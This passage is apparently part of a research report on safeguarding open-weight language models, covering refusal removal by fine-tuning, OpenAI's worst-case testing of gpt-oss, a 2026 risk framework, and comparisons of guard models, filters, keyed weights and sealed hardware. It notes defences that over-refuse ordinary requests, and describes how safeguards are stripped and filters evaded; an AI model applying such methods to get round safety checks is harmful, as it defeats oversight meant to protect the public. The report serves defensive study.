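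Operators can remove a model's refusals and lower its quality without meaning to. Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on conversations in which every answer was safe and many were refusals. Llama-3.1-8B had refused almost all the biology requests, but after this training it complied with 86% of them, and its trivia rating fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

### Testing the worst case before release

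If refusals can be removed so easily, a developer can't judge a release by how the unmodified model behaves. In worst-case testing, the developer removes the refusals from its own model before release, trains it to be as good as possible at something dangerous, and measures the result. The aim is to learn what a capable attacker could get out of the weights while the developer can still withhold them.

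By mid-2025, few publishers seem to have tested their models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it didn't publish its methods or results.

OpenAI published a worst-case test of its open-weight gpt-oss models when it released them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The test used the larger of the two models, which has about 120 billion weights.

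They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while general ability held up, including on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity with the techniques OpenAI uses on its own reasoning models. The biology version also practised searching the web, and the cyber version worked in a terminal on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.

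The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. For biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. The expert scores in the table are human baselines.

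| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with experts and o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge: practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point above o3 | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 | No clear difference |
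| TroubleshootingBench: explaining failures in unpublished protocols | Top-fifth threshold among 12 PhD scientists | Below the experts and o3 | Clearly better |

The results on Gryphon Free Response show most clearly why it matters to test a stripped model. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have revealed almost nothing about the model's knowledge.

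SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The unmodified gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as giving up too early or misjudging how long a command would take. On simulated networks, where a model must chain together the steps of an attack, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints.

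Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries may be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available from open models but didn't substantially advance them. It said this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights.

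### What the test can't rule out

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. Their training dataset was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and further pretraining on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might add knowledge that their method couldn't. Attackers also have more time than OpenAI had, and the weights will still be available when better training methods appear, so a test with 2025 methods can't establish the most that attackers will ever get out of the model.

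The comparison with other open models, by contrast, overstates what the release of gpt-oss added. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Alibaba's, which would probably also have improved, so gpt-oss looks more capable relative to its rivals than it was.

The comparison with o3 provides limited reassurance. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, points out that o3 was already close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, missing only on ProtocolQA. A model that performs slightly worse than o3 may therefore be only a little further from the threshold.

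Outsiders also can't check where that threshold lies. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasoning behind them. The request was one of METR's 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR considered five of the urgent ones implemented, and the one about criteria only partly addressed.

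The review led OpenAI to improve the test by adding training data more like ProtocolQA and correcting an earlier version of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated the models' performance. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could only recommend changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and was not asked whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The choice of attacker also matters. METR notes that OpenAI's scenario left out groups with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague, which makes their tests hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker in advance by technical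 skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

More precise assumptions would make a reassuring result easier to interpret, but they wouldn't make it proof of safety. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If OpenAI had turned gpt-oss into an effective guide to making pathogens, that would have been strong evidence against release. OpenAI's failure to do so is weaker evidence in favour, and its strength depends on how hard and how skilfully OpenAI tried.

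OpenAI's results are also weak evidence about current open models. Every model failed on the simulated networks in 2025. AISI's networks were different, but GLM-5.2's progress through AISI's 32-step attack suggests that open models have improved a lot since then. Publishers of current models need to repeat the test on their own weights.

### What the 2026 framework expects of developers

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers should manage the risks of open-weight models whose capabilities in risky areas are near the frontier. It came out in November 2026 from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the publisher Z.ai.

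Tse and colleagues ask developers to estimate, before training, how large the safety gap will be at their planned model size. They cite Dombrowski and colleagues' finding that the gap widens as models get larger. The uneven results for the 70B Llama models suggest that developers should also forecast the capability of the model with its safeguards removed, since the gap partly reflects how well the original model refuses.

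Before release, developers should attack their own model as an outsider could, by fine-tuning it, editing its weights and altering its internal signals. Tse and colleagues call this a necessary step for open-weight release. They also want the tests to cover changes that many operators make for ordinary reasons, including pruning, quantization and merging. Auditors should have full access to the weights, and developers should compare the results with those of existing models to estimate marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to what people can already get. Developers should retest the affected parts if the training data, architecture or tools change materially.

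The framework describes four kinds of potential attacker, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. Testing against ordinary users alone would miss much of the risk, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it. They also want a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities, since the publisher can't monitor use or withdraw access.

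The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from copies that have been stripped of safeguards or maliciously fine-tuned, and the developer can release the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

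These recommendations are more demanding than testing a finished chat model for refusals, but they leave the developer a lot of discretion. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement of the model's capabilities, its likely users and society's ability to cope, and they set no numerical cut-off for the stripped model's score. Two developers could run the same tests and put the same model in different zones. Z.ai also publishes frontier open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in where the boundaries between zones are set.

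If a developer discovers that a model belongs in the red zone only after publishing its weights, Tse and colleagues can only recommend action by others, such as the sites that host copies and the companies that build on them.

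## What makes a defence compatible with self-hosted weights

Once a publisher has released a model's weights, any further protection has to work on machines that other people control. A defence can be compatible with those machines in two senses. It is "installable" if the operator can add it to their own copy of the model, and "binding" if it still works when the operator wants to remove it. An IT department choosing a safety filter wants to know if the filter is installable, while a regulator considering open release wants to know if it is binding. Many defences for open-weight models are installable, but very few are binding.

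### Levels of access

What an operator can install depends partly on how far into the model the defence has to reach. There are five levels of access:

1. Text: sending prompts and reading answers.
2. Token probabilities: seeing how likely the model rated each token.
3. Activations: reading the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a text.
4. Gradients: computing how a small change to each weight would affect a chosen result, such as the probability of a refusal. Training relies on these.
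5. Permission to change the weights.

Auditors use coarser terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as text only, white-box access as everything on the list, and grey-box access as anything in between.

A customer of a hosted service gets text and sometimes token probabilities, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes. A self-hosting operator has all five levels of access.

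The levels of access aren't strictly ordered, because some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts this as grey-box access. Such fine-tuning can be enough to remove safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

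### Two meanings of "without weight access"

When people describe a defence as working "without weight access", they may mean that the defender can't see the weights. For example, a company that builds a product on a closed model can still filter the text going in and out.

The phrase can also mean that the defence leaves the weights unchanged. For example, *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses a small classifier that reads a model's activations and blocks prompts that look harmful. It needs no fine-tuning and no second language model. A self-hosting operator could install it, but a customer of a hosted service couldn't, because the service doesn't reveal the activations.

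Defences that act before or after the model runs usually need only text. The perplexity filter is an exception because it needs probabilities for the tokens of the prompt. It blocks prompts to which a model assigns very low probability, such as jailbreaks that contain strings of gibberish. A customer whose provider returns probabilities only for the answer would have to run a separate model to use the filter.

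An operator with full access may still find a defence too slow or too expensive. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) gives the example of a mid-sized hospital whose own server handles 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, or about 648,000 requests a day. In one defence listed by Goren and colleagues, several copies of a language model discuss whether a text is harmful, which takes 20 extra model runs per request. To use it, this hospital would need capacity for 300 extra runs every second. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* also sets targets of one or two seconds for the first token of an answer to appear, so a filter that waits for the complete answer would often miss them.

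### The argument from control

The case against relying on filters and other add-ons can be written as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A defence outside the weights runs only if the operator runs it.
2. An operator who wants harmful answers won't run a defence that blocks them.
3. So a defence outside the weights binds only willing operators.

The first premise holds because nothing in a weights file can check whether a filter is running next to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that releasing filters alongside open models can be very valuable, but that they are "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model.

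In the second premise, "willing" has to mean willing to run the defence for whatever reason. Some operators would prefer to have no filter but run one anyway because a law or a contract requires it.

The argument doesn't apply to trained refusals, which an operator who doesn't want them has to remove from the weights. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can only make removal harder.

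### Four operators

A hospital might run a chat model on its own servers so that patient records never leave its network. If its IT department installs a guard model and staff use the chat model through an app they can't reconfigure, only the few people with administrator access to the server can bypass the guard model. For everyone else, the hospital enforces the safeguard as a hosted provider would.

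Suppose someone copies all the hospital's files, including the guard model, to a criminal's laptop. The criminal runs the chat model without the guard model. The chat model still has its trained refusals, but the criminal can remove them or download a copy with them already removed. The argument fully holds in this case, and nothing the hospital installed around the model has any effect.

A hospital that unknowingly downloaded an altered copy is a harder case. It is willing to use defences and they all run, but some depend on the model refusing harmful requests, which it no longer does. A guard model that reads only text works as before, because it classifies the text separately. A system prompt that tells the model to decline harmful requests will probably achieve little. Another defence runs several slightly different versions of a prompt and takes a majority vote, which is useless if the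 model complies with all of them. A perplexity filter still catches gibberish, but a stripped model will answer a plainly worded harmful request, which the filter lets through.

Abliteration would probably remove part of the signal that Goren and colleagues' classifier uses. The classifier combines readings of the model's refusal direction, which abliteration suppresses, with readings from other classifiers that detect more complicated signs of harm in the activations. Those other signs may survive, since models seem to represent harm separately from refusal. This is a prediction, because the published results are for ordinary chat models with their refusals in place.

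The altered copy may also have faults that no safety filter is designed to catch. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often handled by many parties, any of whom could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A guard model trained to detect weapons advice wouldn't detect a wrong drug dose. Existing statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently could show the hospital that its file descends from a known model. The hospital would need to check the publisher's signature to find out whether anyone has since changed the file.

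In the last case, the operator is a cloud company that serves a stripped model to paying customers, who have only text access. If the company runs a guard model, customers can't switch it off, and the service may block as much as the original model refused. A company that advertises an uncensored service probably won't run a guard model.

Unlike the criminal, the company has customers and assets, so a court or regulator can pressure it. Gomes notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes businesses that deploy modified models liable for them. This could persuade a reluctant company to install a filter, though Gomes adds that liability does not address non-commercial misuse. When a cloud company only rents out computers, the customer who loads the weights is the operator and decides which defences run.

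### Withholding part of the model

The argument assumes that the operator has everything needed to run the model. A publisher could withhold part of this, so that even an operator who won't cooperate with the defence can't get the full model.

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose releasing all the weights but keeping secret how some of them should be arranged. The result, which they call a tiered language model, behaves like an ordinary model when run as downloaded. A secret key lists pairs of attention heads and other small units to swap between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. Once an authorised user makes the swaps, the same weights form a second model with extra abilities.

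The publisher has to plan for this from the beginning, because rearranging the weights of a finished model destroys what it has learned. During pretraining, both arrangements learn from public data. The movable weights are updated only through the keyed arrangement, so the public model learns not to depend on them. The publisher then trains only the movable weights, $\theta_S$, on private data, to make this sum small:

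$$L(\theta_S) = L_{\text{private}}(\theta_S) + \beta\, R(\theta_S)$$

$L_{\text{private}}$ is the keyed model's error on the private data. $R$ measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted since this stage began, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift counts.

In one test, the keyed version of a model with 180 million weights learned 400 invented biographies perfectly, while the public version recalled none of them. To simulate an attacker who had half of the biographies, the researchers fine-tuned the public version on that half. It learned those biographies but recalled nothing from the other half. Applying up to 90% of the key also revealed almost nothing.

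This is good evidence that the hidden facts didn't leak, but the public model might still acquire a hidden ability some other way. The public model learned the attacker's half of the biographies as quickly as a model with nothing hidden in it. Someone with suitable material on a dangerous subject could presumably teach the public model that subject too.

The key could also leak, and a publisher can't revoke a key to weights that people have already downloaded. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key to a model with 100 billion weights would take up less than 300 kilobytes. They count this as an advantage because it makes access easy to distribute, but it also makes the key easy to leak. The largest model they tested had only 650 million weights, and they offer no cryptographic proof of security.

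The public keeps most of the benefits of openness under this scheme. Anyone can run, inspect and fine-tune the public version, which lacks only the abilities that the publisher puts behind the key. The scheme doesn't protect refusals, because an operator can still remove them from the public version and an authorised user can remove them from the keyed one.

A publisher can also withhold some of the weights. *SLIP* (2024) describes a design that keeps a small, important part of them on a secure machine while the user's device does most of the computing. If the publisher runs that machine, the user needs the publisher's cooperation for every request and can't work offline. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) gives a mathematical proof that the exchange between the device and the secure machine reveals no more about the secret part than ordinary queries would, but the proof doesn't cover implementation flaws.

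### Sealing the hardware

The other option is to give the operator the whole model inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the operator can't open. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, the manufacturer builds encryption keys into the chip, which uses them to encrypt any data leaving the processor. The chip also isolates the enclave from all other software on the machine, including the owner's.

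*MLCapsule* (2018) set out an early version of the scheme for image classifiers and similar networks. The user downloads the enclave's code, which they can inspect, and starts it on their own computer. The computer then proves to the provider that the genuine code is running in a real enclave, a step called attestation. The provider sends the weights only after this step, and the user's machine stores them in encrypted form. Before each use, the enclave can check the user's input and refuse to process it, and the user couldn't remove this filter without losing the model.

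Google sells a similar modern product. According to its *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, customers can run its closed Gemini models on their own premises inside "confidential virtual machines", which use the same kind of protection. The product runs only on hardware configurations Google has certified, and customers use the models through a chat interface on their local network. Their data stays on site, but they get about the same access to the model as customers of a hosted service.

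*Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that a flaw in any layer of an enclave's software, from the firmware and operating system up to the application, could in principle defeat the protection. The operating system also has to disable the keyboard, mouse and screen. Large models have been hard to fit into enclaves, so some designs send disguised calculations to an ordinary graphics processor. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) attacked this kind of design and recovered the secrets protecting one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes.

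Locks that need fewer resources offer weaker protection. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) scrambled a model's weights using a fingerprint of the authorised device, such as the number of clock cycles a chip takes to do a series of additions. They say that none of their locks provides security on its own.

Sealed hardware can keep safeguards in place against the operator's wishes for as long as the seal holds, but it removes most of what makes a model open. The operator can't read the activations, fine-tune the model freely or move it to another machine. Casper and colleagues don't count split or hardware-locked models as open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users can't run the full model independently. They see such models as possible steps before a full release. A hospital that only wants to keep its data on site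 may not mind the restrictions. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) suggests that open weights may be the best choice for users who want to customise a model as well as host it.

Gomes wants to avoid this trade-off by leaving the weights open and putting controls in AI chips generally. Chips would record training runs, and any workload whose activity couldn't be verified would get only limited computing power. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, as Gomes acknowledges, so a limit low enough to prevent it would also prevent a great deal of ordinary private use. Older chips without the controls would also remain in use.

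### How the defences compare

The table describes each defence as its designers intended it. "Operator" includes a hosted provider, which operates its own model.

| Defence | Access needed | Who can install it | Does it work once the model's refusals are gone? | Does it survive an unwilling operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules in the system prompt | Text | Operator or customer building a product | Probably very little | No |
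| Guard model on prompts or answers | Text | Operator or customer building a product | Yes | No |
| Majority vote over altered prompts | Text, with several runs per request | Operator or customer building a product | No, if the model complies with every version | No |
| Perplexity filter | Token probabilities for the prompt | Operator, or a customer with a separate model | Only against odd-looking prompts | No |
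| Classifier on activations | Activations | Operator | Partly, if it also reads signs of harm other than refusal | No |
| Tamper-resistant safety training | Gradients and permission to change weights | Publisher, or an operator on its own copy | No, because it protects the refusals themselves | Only until the operator pays the cost of removal |
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Control of pretraining | Publisher | Yes, for knowledge the model never learned | Partly, because the operator can supply the knowledge |
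| Secret key to part of the model | Control of pretraining | Publisher | Yes, for the abilities behind the key | Yes, while the key stays secret and nobody teaches the model those abilities |
| Sealed hardware | Control of the machine and its software | Publisher, with a chip maker | Yes, if the enclave contains a separate filter | Yes, while the seal holds, but the weights are no longer open |

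## Defences an operator can add

A hospital that hosts its own chat model and wants it to decline harmful requests needs to know how many harmful answers each defence stops, how much legitimate work it blocks, how many wrong answers it causes and how much computing it uses. It also needs to know whether the defence works without the model's own refusals, since the hospital may have downloaded a copy with its safeguards removed or weakened them by accident.

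*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences on six small chat models from 2024, including Mistral 7B Instruct. The study measured safety with XSTest, a public collection of short prompts. Judging by the study's percentages, 200 of the prompts are unsafe and 250 are safe but sound alarming, such as "How to kill a Python process", although the paper's text gives the two counts the other way round. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to identify refusals. The unsafe prompts are blunt requests, not jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well each defence works against a skilled attacker.

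### Safety prompts

The easiest defence to add is text that the operator includes with every request. It may be a reminder to answer responsibly or an instruction to put safety before helpfulness. Some versions include a few examples of refusals.

An operator can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another. Zhang and colleagues found that a reminder cut the share of unsafe prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 7.5% to 3.0%. It made almost no difference to Mistral, and the DeepSeek, Phi and Qwen models answered slightly more unsafe prompts with it. An instruction to put safety first cut Mistral's rate from 28.0% to 10.6% but more than tripled Llama's, to 25.6%. Llama's score on school maths problems also fell from 81% to 8%, so the instruction seems to have disrupted the model generally.

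A safety prompt relies on the model to refuse. Mistral refused little to begin with, so its response to the safety-first instruction suggests that firm wording can add refusals that training didn't provide. The same wording would probably have less effect on an abliterated copy, because abliteration suppresses the internal signal for refusing, but this is a guess because Zhang and colleagues didn't test any models with their safeguards removed.

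### Guard models

A guard model can check both the prompt and the answer, so the chat model doesn't have to refuse anything. Removing the chat model's safeguards doesn't change how the guard model judges a given text, but it does mean the guard model has more harmful answers to catch.

Researchers often score guard models with F1, which combines two measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Recall ($R$) is the share of harmful texts that the guard model flags. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) collected scores from papers published in 2024 and 2025 for two public test sets. BeaverTails tests whether a guard model recognises harmful answers, and AEGIS 2.0 tests whether it recognises harmful prompts.

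| Guard model | Weights | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on AEGIS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 7 billion | 89.9 | not reported |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | 86.7 | not reported |
| GPT-4, used as a judge | undisclosed | 86.1 | not reported |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 84.4 | 81.9 |
| Aegis-Guard | 7 billion | 74.7 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 71.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | not reported | 77.3 |

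BeaverDam comes from the same project as the BeaverTails test set, which probably helps its score. Guard models can do much worse on text unlike their training data. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on four other test sets. Its accuracy averaged 58%, and was 38% on one set that mixed tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. This test is a little unfair to Llama Guard, because many of the prompts in the other three sets were written for image generators.

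Llama Guard also made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' study, where it checked only the models' answers. The share of unsafe prompts that Mistral answered fell from 28.0% to 25.5%, a difference of five prompts out of 200. For the DeepSeek and Gemma models, the share rose by about 2 percentage points. A filter that can only block answers can't make a model answer more often, so differences of this size are probably noise. The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit, because GPT-4o-mini looked for refusals. A model that responded to an unsafe prompt with harmless advice could count as having failed, even though Llama Guard would be right to let the advice through.

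Attackers can also target the guard model. Khatri and colleagues cite studies in which inserting unusual characters into a prompt got past commercial filters, including ones from Microsoft and Meta, up to 100% of the time.

### Altering the prompt and comparing answers

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, targets jailbreaks that contain a string of gibberish that works only if every character is right. The operator's software makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a few characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal.

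Suppose the model refuses each altered copy with probability $r$, independently of the others. With five copies, the chance that at least three are refusals is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, r^k (1-r)^{5-k}$$

If the changes usually break the jailbreak and $r$ is 0.7, the vote produces a refusal 84% of the time. If the model is stripped and $r$ is 0.05, the vote produces a refusal about 0.1% of the time. Voting makes the model's more likely response even more likely, so a stripped model refuses even less often.

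SmoothLLM had little effect on Zhang and colleagues' blunt prompts, which contain no gibberish for its random changes to disrupt. The largest improvement was in Qwen2-7B, which answered 11% of unsafe prompts instead of 15%. SmoothLLM was also the slowest defence they tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised latency and energy use by more than 400%, and the maths score fell from 81% to 55%, perhaps because random changes can alter the numbers in a problem.

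Having the model paraphrase a request before answering it was worse than using no defence. Llama-3.1-8B answered 31.5% of the unsafe prompts with paraphrasing and 7.5% without any defence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase often keeps the request's harmful intent. It may also remove the wording that the model had learned to refuse.

A perplexity filter looks for gibberish directly. For a prompt of $n$ tokens it computes

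$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

and blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold. The more surprising the tokens are to a language model, the higher the perplexity. The filter doesn't depend on refusals, but it can't detect a harmful request in ordinary English. In the 2026 study it lowered the share of unsafe prompts answered by at most 3.5 points.

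The same filter blocked 43% to 45% of ordinary requests from Open Assistant, a collection of real people's messages to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues still say that simple filters like this one are often the "safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because scores on maths and knowledge tests hardly changed. Few hospitals would accept a filter that blocks so many ordinary requests. A higher threshold would block fewer of them but let more gibberish through.

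### Asking a model to judge its own answer

In self-examination, the software prompts a language model to say whether a finished answer is harmful. This can be a fresh run of the model that wrote the answer. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tried this early on with Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *LLM Self Defense*. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model.

When the question came after the answer, Llama 2 caught 98% of its own harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. When the question came first, it wrongly flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including one about how to open a spreadsheet. Its false alarm rates were higher on GPT-3.5's harmless answers, at 38% with the question last and 80% with the question first. GPT-3.5 made no false alarms on its own answers, but zero errors in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%,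 which would mean many false alarms on a busy service.

Phute and colleagues concluded that self-examination reduced attack success to "virtually 0". Zhang and colleagues tested the same method three years later and found almost no benefit. The share of unsafe prompts answered stayed at 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 28.0% to 25.6% for Mistral. The tests differ in difficulty. For the Llama 2 part of their test, Phute and colleagues hand-picked explicitly harmful answers, which are easy to recognise, while answers to XSTest prompts are often milder.

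Self-examination might still work after a model's refusals are removed, because judging a text is a different task from declining a request. Neither of these two studies tested this. An operator who doubts the modified model's judgement can have an unmodified model judge the text instead, as a guard model.

Another defence, Self-Defend, has a model examine the request before answering it. Of the 11 defences, it stopped the most unsafe answers on five of the six models, but it also made some models refuse a large share of harmless requests.

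### Safety against usefulness

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. The refusal columns include only full refusals. The "ordinary requests" come from Open Assistant, and the maths score is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Defence | Unsafe prompts answered | Alarming but safe prompts refused | Ordinary requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
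| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Reminder to be responsible | 27.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 54% |
| Instruction to put safety first | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 48% |
| Examples of refusals | 35.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 54% |
| Llama Guard on answers | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 44% |
| Self-examination | 25.6% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 55% |
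| Analysing the user's intention first | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% |

With Self-Defend, Mistral answered only two of the 200 unsafe prompts, but it refused two-thirds of ordinary requests and could no longer do maths. The side effects were much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of unsafe prompts it answered fell from 7.5% to 1.5%, its refusals of ordinary requests rose only from 1.6% to 4.4%, and its maths score didn't change. A defence that asks a model to judge requests depends on how well the model judges them, and Mistral seems to have judged them poorly.

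The safety-first instruction lowered Mistral's score on a set of health questions from 42% to 16%, and its accuracy at following instructions from 51% to 37%. The table doesn't include these drops, and without them the instruction looks like the best compromise for Mistral.

Llama Guard's effect on the health questions is harder to explain. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 53% to 15% when Llama Guard checked its answers, although the model refused hardly any more ordinary requests than before. Several unrelated defences produced nearly the same low score. The questions have up to ten options, so 15% is not far above guessing, and part of the drop may come from how the test extracted answers. A hospital would have to try the filter on its own medical questions.

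### Stepping in while the model writes

An operator who can see token probabilities can change how the software picks each token. One method uses a second copy of the model with extra training in refusing, and mixes the two copies' probabilities for each possible next token $x$:

$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{chat}}(x) + \alpha\, p_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

Suppose a stripped model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 95% of the time and "Sorry" 1% of the time, while the safer copy starts with "Sure" 5% of the time and "Sorry" 90% of the time. If $\alpha$, the weight on the safer copy, is 0.8, the mixture starts with "Sure" 23% of the time and "Sorry" 72% of the time. A model tends to continue in the tone it started in, so the software may need the safer copy only for the first few tokens.

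The refusals come from the second copy, so the method can work on a stripped model. But a hospital that has a trustworthy copy could run that copy instead. The method makes more sense when a hospital has fine-tuned a model for medical work, accidentally weakened its refusals, and wants to keep the new skills.

Other methods check the answer while the model is generating it. In RAIN, from 2023, the model rates its own partial answer and goes back if the rating is poor. According to Phute and colleagues, this adds 300% to generation time.

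Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, found a cheaper way to check partial answers. They train the model to answer a short question about whether a request, or its own answer so far, is harmful. The software compares the probabilities of the words "harmful" and "harmless" and stops if "harmful" is more likely. Otherwise it lets the model write more tokens before the next check. The number is

$$k = \gamma \cdot p(\text{harmless})$$

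with $\gamma$ typically set to 32. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95, it writes about 30 more tokens, and if it gives 0.55, about 18. Each check reuses the calculations that the model has already done for the conversation, so it adds little work.

Jiang and Pan designed this defence for a provider whose customers fine-tune its model, perhaps on harmful examples, and then use jailbreaks to disguise their requests. They report that it beat existing defences on Llama-2-7B and two newer small models. The software stops the answer, so the model doesn't have to refuse, but the ability to judge is in the model's weights. A downloaded copy has that ability only if someone trained it in, and further fine-tuning could weaken it, just as fine-tuning weakens refusals.

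### Classifiers that read activations

An operator can also block harmful requests with a small classifier that reads the chat model's activations before the model starts to answer. Khatri and colleagues built one for Llama-3.1-8B. It has 12.6 million weights, 0.16% as many as Llama. It scored 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0, higher than every guard model with a score on that set, and 82.7 on BeaverTails. It also scored 99.1 on WildJailbreak, but they used only that set's plain requests and left out the jailbreaks.

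Each of those scores came from a classifier trained and tested on the same collection, so the score partly reflects the classifier's familiarity with that collection. An operator can rely on such a classifier only to the extent that it has learned to recognise harm rather than the style of one collection.

Liu and colleagues argue that a model's activations carry a real signal of harm, even when the model complies. They trained a classifier on each layer's activations in seven Llama and Qwen chat models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Disguising harmful requests, for example as role-play, reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of classifiers on the middle layers by only 6%. Liu and colleagues infer that the models still registered the harm and that later layers overrode it.

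The Sentinel defence combines activations from several layers whose errors tend to differ. It averaged 90% to 94% accuracy on the test sets where Llama Guard 3 averaged 58%. On 5,000 jailbreak prompts it scored 91%, compared with 72% for the best of three earlier defences that also read a model's internals.

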